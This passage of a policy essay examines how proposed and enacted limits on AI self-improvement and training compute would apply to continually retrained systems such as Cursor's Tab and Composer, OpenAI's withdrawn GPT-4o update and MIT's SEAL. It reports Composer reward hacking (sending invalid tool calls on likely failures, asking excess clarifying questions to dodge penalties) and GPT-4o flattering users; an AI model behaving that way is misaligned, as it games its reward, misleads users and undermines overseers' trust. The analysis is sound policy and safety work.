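She might begin with "to a substantial extent". This phrase probably protects most notes and small edits to instructions, because a one-line note about a database is not a substantial amount of AI research, if it is research at all. It protects the overnight retraining much less, since software may do nearly all of that work. Like "major role" in *A Narrow Path*, the phrase is also vague, because nobody has said how much is substantial, or whether to measure the AI's share of a project or the size of its contribution.

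The approval test is more useful for retraining. An operator has a good argument that the system lacks material autonomy if it writes down the retraining recipe, has a person approve it and prevents the pipeline from changing it. The argument is weaker for an assistant that edits its own instructions several times a day, because by design nobody decides those edits in advance. The operator could seek approval for the general editing method, but the more freedom that method leaves, the harder it is to argue that a person specified or approved the design.

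The proportionality requirement applies only to the precautions under clause 13. The Home Secretary must keep the burden on each developer proportionate to the risk that its activities will materially improve a listed skill. She must also explain to Parliament why the precautions restrict no more than the threats require, and review that explanation at least every six months. A company that sells a note-taking assistant might therefore have to do very little under clause 13, but these requirements do not limit the offence of automated AI research in clause 14 or the main offences in clause 7.

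A better argument may rest on the general definition of an accelerant, which covers only objectives that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. Teaching an assistant to start a database does neither. But the draft orders the Home Secretary to list automated AI research as an accelerant, so a prosecutor would reply that Parliament had already decided that everything within the definition of automated AI research counts. The draft lets the Home Secretary add accelerants but gives her no express power to exempt anything from one.

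Parliament could add an exemption, but it would have to address both triggers. Exempting approved updates would not help an operator whose approved retraining had made a system good at hacking. Exempting harmless updates would leave open whether an agent may keep redesigning its own training without approval if no listed skill improves.

Some updates would escape the bill because of where they take place, regardless of their risk. Under clause 38, a person commits no offence solely through activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom. The bill might therefore not cover an operator that retrains its model on American servers, while saving the same assistant's notes on a laptop in Leeds is an activity within the UK.

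### The American bill

Sanders and Casar announced their bill as "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both bills went to committee. They had poor prospects in a Republican-controlled Congress from the start, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders intends to revive his in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

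The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. According to The Standard, the pause in the House version would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause.

For products that learn in use, the pause matters more at first than the ban. If the coding assistant ran on a covered model, its overnight retraining would have to stop, however small or well supervised the updates were. "Modified" could even cover repairs such as OpenAI's reversal of its GPT-4o update, so under a strict reading of the pause, a company would need an exception before it could fix its product. Whether an agent modifies the system by writing notes depends, as it did in Beijing, on whether the memory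 store is part of the system.

After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. That would be manageable for a model that changes twice a year, but if a model changes every night, the new department would have to decide whether each checkpoint is a new deployment or whether one approval covers the series.

The permanent ban instead applies based on a system's capabilities, regardless of how it acquired them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition also covers systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such capabilities and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors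 call the "corporate death penalty".

The phrase about modification prevents a developer from avoiding the ban by releasing a model just below the threshold and leaving customers to add the tools or fine-tuning that would push it past. The phrase also makes it harder to avoid the ban by splitting a system into separate products, since they are easy to combine.

The phrase is much less clear for a system that modifies itself. "Easily" could refer to effort, but a system that learns in use changes without any effort from anyone. On this reading, it would be illegal on the day of release if its learning would eventually take it past human performance, and a regulator would have to predict years of learning to know this. "Easily" could instead refer to distance, so that the ban would cover only systems already close to surpassing human performance. That is more practical, but someone would have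 to decide how close is too close, and a fast learner could surpass human performance between two inspections.

On either reading, the phrase is a poor way to single out continual learning. Two copies of the coding assistant could have identical weights, with memory switched on in only one. If notes could make that copy superintelligent, the other could easily be modified to reach the same result by switching its memory on. The ban would therefore treat both copies alike, even though only one is changing.

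The phrase may have been dropped. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' press release from the day of introduction, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The definition does not mention modification. The Standard gives a similar definition of what the House bill forbids. This is weak evidence, because a short account can leave out part of a definition. The Standard adds that the bill would restrict systems that could help to create superintelligence, and in the press release Casar says it would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The words "instead of humans" might exempt tools that only assist researchers, but they again raise the British question of how much a person must contribute.

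If the phrase is gone, systems that become superintelligent after release pose a different problem. According to the press release, no person or entity may "develop or deploy" superintelligence. Suppose an operator lawfully releases a system below the threshold for superintelligence, and the system learns enough during ordinary use to cross it. The operator may have done nothing since the release except leave the system running. A prosecutor would have to argue that this counts as development and establish roughly when the system crossed the threshold.

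## Rules that count computing power

Applying a ban on large training runs mostly takes arithmetic, whereas applying a ban on superintelligence requires someone to judge what a system can do. The computing used in a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. More computing tends to produce a more capable model, so lawmakers can set a ceiling in FLOP without defining "improve".

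### A draft treaty with three ceilings

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose worldwide ceilings on the computing power used to train AI. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce these limits. They would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that beforehand, so they use computing power as a proxy. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

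The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP but within those limits need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. These limits are low compared with existing models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. The post-training limit is meant for these older models. Many of them already have public weights, so the coalition could not stop people from using them, but it could stop large modifications.

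A training run is any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including its weights, by gradient descent or another kind of search or learning. The definition lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and iterative self-play, in which a model practises against itself. The coding assistant's overnight retraining is therefore a training run, and it is also post-training because it follows the model's first round of training. The operator would have to ask whether an AI had played a "major role" in the update under ControlAI's plan, but it makes no difference under the draft treaty whether engineers or the assistant designed it.

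Before a run above 10²² FLOP, the country concerned would have to report it to the coalition's technical body, with all the code, all the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body would also approve in advance a set of small changes that engineers could make to the procedure during the run, which is a narrow form of standing approval.

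A fixed ceiling gets weaker as training methods get better. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third every year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of such progress by itself. They therefore restrict research too, including:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically cut the computing required
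- methods of spreading training across sites that nobody monitors
- more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them

The technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it does not advance general cognitive abilities.

The first category in the research article begins with the word "Improvements", so someone has to decide which improvements are significant or dramatic, a problem the ceilings avoid. If the coding assistant found a way to learn the same amount from half the data, the technical body would have to judge whether this was restricted research or ordinary work on a coding product.

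### Whether small updates add up

The draft's fifteen articles contain no rule that successive training runs count together. The ceilings apply to "any training run", so an operator could argue that each night's retraining is a separate run, far too small to need approval. But the commentary describes the ceilings as limits on "the total operations used to train an AI", which would include every night's retraining. A loop in which each cycle starts from the previous cycle's weights also looks much like the iterative processes in the definition.

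Scher and colleagues probably intend the ceilings to apply to total training compute, since otherwise anyone could exceed them through a series of smaller runs. They do forbid owners to split up a cluster of chips, or rotate chips among sites, to avoid monitoring, and they restrict research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the ceilings. But an operator that retrains every night because its customers' code keeps changing is not trying to evade anything, and the draft does not specify when its count should start or whether it ever resets. Such an operator would also struggle to comply with the reporting duty, because it cannot estimate the total FLOP of a loop with no planned end. Requiring operators to add up all the training behind each checkpoint would remove most of the doubt, though the rule would need an exception for models whose first training run was already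 over the limit.

### Two enacted approaches

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and specifies which training counts toward that total. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative. Because the rule names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, an operator would have a weak argument for excluding one night's update as too small to be material.

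California allows models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises the law as requiring the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. A developer that miscounts its computing power may therefore owe disclosures in California, but under the draft treaty it may have carried out a prohibited training run.

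In the European Union, whether retraining creates a new model depends on who does it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the AI Act's rules on models that can perform a wide range of tasks. These are separate from the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Under the guidelines, a model remains the same model however many times its original provider updates it. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) summarizes this as "never a new model". A provider that retrains its model every night therefore doesn't have to treat each version as a new model, but it must keep its documentation up to date.

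The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider must then assess and reduce that risk continuously. In its guidelines, the Commission treats small updates as adding to this total. It expects providers below the threshold to track their computing throughout the model's life and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the total has passed, or will pass, the threshold. A provider could object that the Act's preamble refers to computing meant to enhance a model "prior to deployment", which might exclude retraining after release. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

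Under a separate test in the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly, but calls the threshold only "indicative". The new provider has to document only the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. The guidelines refer to "the modification" in the singular and don't specify whether a year of small updates counts as one modification or hundreds, so downstream companies have the same problem as operators under the draft treaty.

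### An invented example

Suppose the coding assistant runs on a model with 30 billion active parameters, which are the weights it uses to process each token, or small piece of text. The operator retrains it on 5 billion tokens per cycle. These figures are invented, although the interval of five hours between cycles matches a real one at Cursor. The Commission's guidelines give a common approximation for training compute:

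C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The guidelines give the formula for models that use all their weights on every token. For other models, the number of active parameters is a reasonable substitute for P. One cycle uses 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁹) = 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 9% of the draft treaty's lowest threshold. At one cycle every five hours, a year has 1,752 cycles, which together use about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

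The original training run also matters under some of the rules. If it used 15 trillion tokens, another invented figure, it cost 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model would then have to be older than the treaty, because nobody could lawfully train it afterwards without a special exemption. If all cycles count together, the running total passes each ceiling as follows:

| Ceiling | What the total includes | Cycle that passes it | When |
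|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, approval needed: 10²² | Updates only | 12th | Day 3 |
| Draft treaty, post-training ban: 10²³ | Updates only | 112th | Day 24 |
| EU, downstream company: a third of the original, 9 × 10²³ | Updates only | 1,001st | Day 209 |
| Draft treaty, training ban: 10²⁴ | Updates only | 1,112th | Day 232 |
| EU, presumed systemic risk: 10²⁵ | Original run and updates | 8,112th | After about 4.6 years |
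| California, frontier model: 10²⁶ | Original run and updates | 108,112th | After about 62 years |

No single cycle exceeds any of these ceilings, and the treaty leaves open whether cycles are counted separately or added together. If they are counted separately, the operator can continue indefinitely without asking anyone. If they are added together, the operator needs inspectors on site by the third day and must stop before the end of the month.

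A downstream company that could not find out or estimate how much computing power the original training run used would pass the EU's substitute threshold, and take on a provider's duties, on day 8 instead of day 209. California's rule on adding up computing power makes little difference here, but it would matter for a model that started just under 10²⁶ operations.

The treaty's rules on chips would fill part of the gap. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, this loop needs about 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips running continuously. The draft requires any cluster with the power of more than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility, so inspectors could detect the retraining even if no single cycle needed approval. An operator with exactly 16 chips would escape that monitoring, could complete a cycle about every 16 hours, and would pass a total of 10²³ operations in about 73 days.

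The sums are also approximate. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure. At 10²⁵ FLOP, that margin is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or nearly two years of these cycles. Providers must also count the computing used to generate private synthetic data when they work out whether a model poses systemic risk. If a model writes 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. The simple formula omits this computing, so an operator that makes much of its own training data would cross the European threshold sooner than the table indicates.

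### What the count leaves out

The assistant's note about the local database adds nothing to any of these totals, because the little computing it takes to write is inference, the ordinary running of a trained model, and not training. The draft treaty's definition of methods for creating frontier models expressly excludes those that do not alter parameters, "such as prompting". An assistant could therefore fill a skill library and rewrite its scaffold every day for years without adding to its training total. A long search for a better scaffold might use a lot of computing on test tasks, but that would not count as training either.

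The gains from memory in *Learning on the Job* showed that these uncounted changes can matter. Scher and colleagues note that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better on a critical test, and they want the technical body to watch for such gains. Their commentary also extends the research restrictions to algorithms used in inference. But they focus on training because controls on inference would be more invasive, and they hope to stop before any model is dangerous just to run.

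This is a reasonable plan if the treaty comes early enough. It would halt the training of stronger models but let people keep using existing ones. The more capable those models are when the treaty is signed, the more a better memory or scaffold could add. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence through inference alone. That judgement is harder to rely on now that Anthropic's models write most of the code the company merges.

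The Commission can partly remedy this by designating a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. But officials then have to judge the model's capabilities, which counting computing power was meant to make unnecessary.

Even for changes to the weights, the count measures the computing power used, not what the model learned. A cycle that teaches the assistant to indent code with two spaces uses as much as one that teaches it to exploit security holes. The mismatch is worst for recursive self-improvement. If an AI found a way to train its successors with fewer FLOP, the total could fall as capabilities rose. The draft treaty would then have to rely on its research restrictions, which are worded more vaguely.

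Under the Commission's accounting rules, providers need not count experiments that improve a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory work that leads engineers to a more efficient technique. If the coding assistant ran the experiments and rewrote the training recipe itself, the wording of this exclusion would not cover them, and the operator would probably have to count them. The computing total would then depend partly on whether humans or the assistant made the improvement, but this would not affect whether anyone had to approve the change.

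## Cursor: a coding model retrained on its users every few hours

The company behind the code editor Cursor has retrained two of its models on users' behaviour and released new versions several times a day. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit as she types, and Composer powers Cursor's coding agent. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and the editor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

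The company described the Tab loop in September 2025 and the Composer loop in March 2026. All the performance figures for both loops come from the company itself.

### How Tab learns from a rejected suggestion

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves her cursor, the Tab model predicts what she will do next. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, which she accepts by pressing Tab or rejects by doing something else. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jain, so the company has a large record of what people accept and reject.

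Cursor wanted to show fewer useless suggestions, so it retrained the Tab model to stop producing them rather than adding a filter. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot had such a filter, a small separate model that scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%.

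This takes a reward, a number that tells the training program how good each action was. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, showing it earns on average:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A model that maximises this reward will show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The real reward is more complicated, because it also depends on the size of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

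The training program then changes the weights by a policy gradient method, which relies on this formula:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s, θ)]

θ stands for the weights, s for the state of the programmer's code, a for what the model did, R for the reward and π for the probability the model gave that action. J is the average reward, and ∇J is the direction in which to move the weights to raise it. Each suggestion that users saw changes the weights slightly, making similar suggestions more likely if it was accepted and less likely if it was rejected. Showing nothing has a reward of 0, so it doesn't change the weights directly, but it becomes more likely when rejections make the alternatives less likely.

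The formula works only for actions that the current weights produced, so after each update the company has to release the new checkpoint to users and collect their reactions before it can update the weights again. Deployment is therefore part of the training, and in September 2025 each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain's account doesn't mention any test between training and release, although the company may well have run some.

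The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. For the same number of requests, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had to dismiss far fewer. This looks much more like a better fit to users than a gain in capability, since the model mainly learned when to suggest nothing. The totals don't rule out that it also learned to make some harder suggestions and dropped some easy ones.

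GitHub got similar results for Copilot's next-edit model by a much slower route. It trained dozens of candidates a month but released only three major updates in 2025 after the launch. GitHub ran targeted tests on every candidate, then had engineers there and at Microsoft use it daily. It tried the most promising candidates on a small share of real requests. Over the summer, nearly 30 candidates proved too weak to replace the May model. The November release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. The two companies started from different models, so this is not a fair comparison of their methods, but it suggests that such a product can improve without retraining every two hours.

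Outsiders have also rebuilt the mechanism. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar loop in Continue, an open-source coding tool, though it wasn't built to check Cursor's results. The software records an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A good suggestion therefore counts as rejected if the user takes longer than that to consider it.

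### Composer and its loopholes

Composer works through longer tasks, so the feedback it gets from users is harder to interpret than a single key press. Developers mostly train such models in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that training on real interactions avoids the error introduced by simulating the user.

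Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. The company's software turns these into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. The company then runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, it deploys the checkpoint about five hours after the cycle began.

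The company measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares outcomes between users given different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error. The results also provide little evidence about capability, because a shorter delay doesn't enable the agent to do anything new, and users might complain less either because the work was better or because the agent had become more agreeable.

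Composer also learned two unwanted behaviors. To read a file or run a command, the model issues a tool call, a request in a fixed format. The company originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a failed attempt received a negative reward and a discarded one received none. The company fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

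The other case was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question. Such questions are sometimes appropriate, but the reward never discouraged asking more of them, and the rate of editing would have collapsed if the company had not intervened. Staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

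Both cases are reward hacking, and the rewards involved have the same structure as Tab's. Tab earns 0 for showing nothing, and its designers wanted it to use that option when a suggestion would probably fail. Composer's designers had created similar safe options by accident, and the model learned to use them just as easily. The mathematics is the same for the intended lesson and the unintended ones. People wrote the reward and chose the tests, but no one decided that a particular update should teach the model to send broken tool calls.

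Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes reward hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users who need working code will complain, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. This argument is plausible for broken tool calls but less reassuring about the clarifying questions, because the company says its own monitoring found that problem, not its users or the tests that each checkpoint had to pass.

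More recent announcements leave it unclear whether the loop still runs. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes several new training methods but doesn't mention live retraining, and neither does Cursor's statement on joining SpaceX. The company released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removed a feature from a program and the model had to rebuild it. Composer 2.5 once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API.

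The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, which is outside evidence that the model is strong. But the ranking covers the whole product, so it can't show how much of the product's quality, if any, came from live retraining.

### An approved update that flattered users

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 went through a slower cycle than Cursor's, with more human review. OpenAI had released several earlier updates that changed the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024.

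OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the week the update was withdrawn, explained that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, published a few days later, said that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

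Before release, the offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the evaluations used to decide on deployment measured it. The main warning came from expert testers. Staff chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

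This weakens the argument that real users will expose a bad reward. Users did help to expose ChatGPT's flattery after the full release, but user feedback had also encouraged it, and users in the trial liked the result. Cursor has some protection that ChatGPT lacks, because code eventually has to run and a programmer will probably delete an edit that doesn't work. But a count of dissatisfied messages is similar to a count of thumbs-down clicks, and an agreeable agent could lower that count without writing better code.

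The GPT-4o case supports having people in the process, even though they made the wrong decision. An automatic rule that released any model with good test scores would have released this one too, and the testers' doubts would never have come up. OpenAI promised to approve each model's behaviour explicitly before launch and to block a launch over such doubts even when the test scores are good. This approach suits a company that releases a few major updates a year. Its testers spend significant time with each new model, which would be hard to do for Composer every five hours and harder still for Tab, which produces 12 checkpoints a day on a two-hour cycle.

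### How the proposals would treat the loop

At Cursor, people wrote a program that adjusted the models' weights using feedback from users, and they set its schedule. Neither the models nor any person decided what each update would teach. The updates most closely resemble changes made under standing approval. The proposed bans differ considerably in how they treat this arrangement.

| Proposal | Would it catch Cursor's loop? | Fact that could change the answer |
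|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | Probably not | No person approves the individual checkpoints |
| ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* | Not Tab, and Composer is unclear | An AI model produces most of the rewards |
| Moratorium on closed-loop AI | Yes | An engineer reviews every update |
| British draft bill | Probably not | The model gets better at breaking into systems |
| American pause | Only if the model is large enough | Training took at least 10²⁵ FLOP |
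| Draft treaty on computing power | Not a single cycle | All the cycles count together |

Cursor's best argument under the Beijing red line is that its models don't improve themselves. By the company's account, neither Tab nor Composer starts a training run or writes its own reward. If a regulator replied that the AI system includes the training program, Cursor would need to show human approval and assistance. It could easily show assistance, because engineers built the loop and repaired the reward after each hack. Approval would be harder to show, because Jackson and colleagues write that "we deploy the checkpoint" if the results are good, which could mean that an engineer reads the scores or that a program compares them with a threshold. If a program makes the decision, Cursor would have only standing approval, which may not be enough.

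Whether ControlAI's plan would apply to Cursor's training depends on how much of the work an AI does. For Tab, programmers supply the feedback by pressing a key and ordinary software does the rest, so the only AI involved is the one being trained. Composer is less clear, because something has to decide whether a user's message shows dissatisfaction, and the company hasn't explained whether a language model does this. GitHub uses a large reasoning model to grade the suggestions that Copilot's model makes during reinforcement learning. A ban on AIs improving AIs might therefore apply more readily to GitHub's releases, which people tested for weeks or months, than to a Cursor model that changed every two hours.

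The British draft also counts generating training signals as AI research, but both companies could probably rely on its exemption for methods that a person approved in advance. Acceptance rates and dissatisfied messages don't show whether either model has gained a dangerous skill, so a regulator would have to test successive checkpoints for their ability to break into computer systems. Composer 2.5's workarounds are a reason to run such tests, since reading caches and decompiling programs are also useful to an attacker, although the model did this on synthetic tasks and not in the live loop.

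The proposal on closed-loop AI fits Cursor best, because Cursor's training loop depends on feeding the results of the model's actions back into its weights. The proposal was meant to have a person judge the change to the weights, but Cursor's users don't see that change. With hundreds of millions of requests a day, Cursor could claim to have more humans in the loop than anyone, but each of them judges only a suggestion about her own code. An engineer who reviewed each checkpoint would come closer to what the proposal intended, but might have little evidence to judge by, as the case of the GPT-4o testers shows.

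Cursor hasn't published the figures needed to tell whether the rules on computing power cover its models. It built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes further pretraining on a mix of data that emphasised code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. The Indian Express reports that, according to Cursor's Lee Robinson, only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model. If that is right and the base model took at least 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Composer 2 passed 10²⁵ FLOP and the American pause would apply to it.

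A single update would be far below the draft treaty's limits. Composer 2.5 uses 32 billion active parameters, so by the usual approximation an update would require approval only if it used at least about 52 billion training tokens. In Europe, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if it uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. By Robinson's figure, Cursor used about three times the original compute, so it would qualify. Its later updates would then presumably count as versions of the same model.

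The GPT-4o update would pass every test of human approval. It would also pass the British test of dangerous skills, which doesn't list flattery. Only a rule based on computing power might have stopped it, and for reasons unrelated to the flattery. Bans on self-improvement are meant to prevent a different danger, so missing this update wouldn't mean they had failed at their purpose, but lawmakers shouldn't expect an approval requirement to catch bad updates of this kind.

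A ban on retraining models every few hours would not by itself stop companies from learning from their users. Cursor says the training data for Grok 4.5, which it developed jointly with SpaceXAI, included trillions of tokens recording how developers work with Cursor's agents. That data went into a named model rather than a stream of small updates. If a law forced every operator to work this way, users' behaviour would still shape the weights, but each version would stay in place long enough for people to test it properly.

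## Models that produce their own training updates

Cursor's models influenced their own training only indirectly, by making suggestions that users accepted or rejected. Researchers have built experimental models with more direct influence over their training. Some write their own training material, and others have weights that change as they read.

### SEAL's two loops

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model reads a text and writes a "self-edit", which can contain new training text, training settings, or both. The researchers compare this to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam instead of rereading the originals.

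An inner loop tries out the self-edit by fine-tuning the model on it:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

Here θ is the model's weights, SE is the self-edit, SFT is supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) and θ′ is the updated weights. The updated model then takes a test, and its score shows whether the self-edit helped.

An outer loop uses these scores to teach the model to write better self-edits. In the main experiment, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The researchers' software tried each one three times, kept the best for each passage and fine-tuned the original model on those 50 self-edits. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The researchers had also tried two more elaborate algorithms, but found the training unstable.

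The outer loop discards θ′ after scoring it, and the next round starts from the original weights plus whatever the model learned from the winning self-edits. The lasting change is therefore mainly that the model writes better self-edits. In Yudkowsky's terms, that is a gain in the capacity to improve, but returns diminished after two rounds.

### What SEAL learned and what it forgot

Zweiger and colleagues first tested whether a model could absorb facts from passages and then answer questions without the passages in its context. They used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and passages from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. The model could already understand these passages when they were in its context. The researchers prompted it to list each passage's implications and used the lists as training material. In a harder version, they trained it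 on 200 passages together and asked all 974 questions about them.

| Training material | Correct, one passage | Correct, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications from the original model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications from SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL did slightly better than GPT-4.1, a much larger model, on single passages and clearly better on 200. The outer loop improved the self-edits, but the researchers got a larger gain by changing one line of the prompt by hand. When they asked the original model to rewrite each passage instead of listing its implications, it scored 49.4% on single passages without any reinforcement learning. Two rounds of the outer loop then raised this to 55.6%.

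The second test used puzzles from ARC, which require inferring a rule from a few examples. In each self-edit, the model chose which ready-made transformations, such as rotations, to apply to the examples, how large each adjustment to the weights should be, and how many times to go through the data. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about 1 billion parameters, solved none of the eight test puzzles just by reading the examples. After the outer loop, 29 of its 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings, and it solved all eight with settings designed by people. The result therefore shows that the model learned to choose training settings, but reveals little about its ability on ARC as a whole.

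People supplied most of the setup around the self-edits, including the prompts, transformations, passages, and questions with reference answers. Zweiger and colleagues consider the need for ready-made questions a limitation and suggest that the model could write its own while the passage is still in its context. This would let SEAL learn from any text, but it would remove the main human check on whether what the model learned was true.

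Catastrophic forgetting is a more immediate obstacle. A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so adjusting them for a new task can damage performance on old ones. To measure this, the researchers gave the model eight passages in sequence, updated its weights after each one and retested it on the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. SEAL had no protection against forgetting, and the researchers suggest penalising self-edits that harm earlier tasks.

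Forgetting currently limits how long a model can usefully keep editing itself, which should reassure people who fear a runaway process. But it is also a danger, because an update that makes a model forget some old facts might also undo some of its safety training. This experiment tested only the model's recall of passages.

A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), applies the method to the newer Qwen3-8B. The paper defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system intends to modify itself, including changes to its scaffold. Both studies, however, let the model produce only training data and settings.

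### SEAL under the proposed bans

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would forbid a language model from training itself by optimising its own parameters, which is almost exactly what SEAL does. The plan's broader ban on AIs improving AIs would also cover training a model on implications written by GPT-4.1. The Beijing red line might treat the two cases differently, because a model that learns from GPT-4.1's text has not improved "itself", even though the two methods scored less than a point apart. Zweiger and colleagues mention a version in which a teacher model writes the self-edits for a student. A developer using that version could argue that neither model improves itself, unless the retrained student counts as a new AI system.

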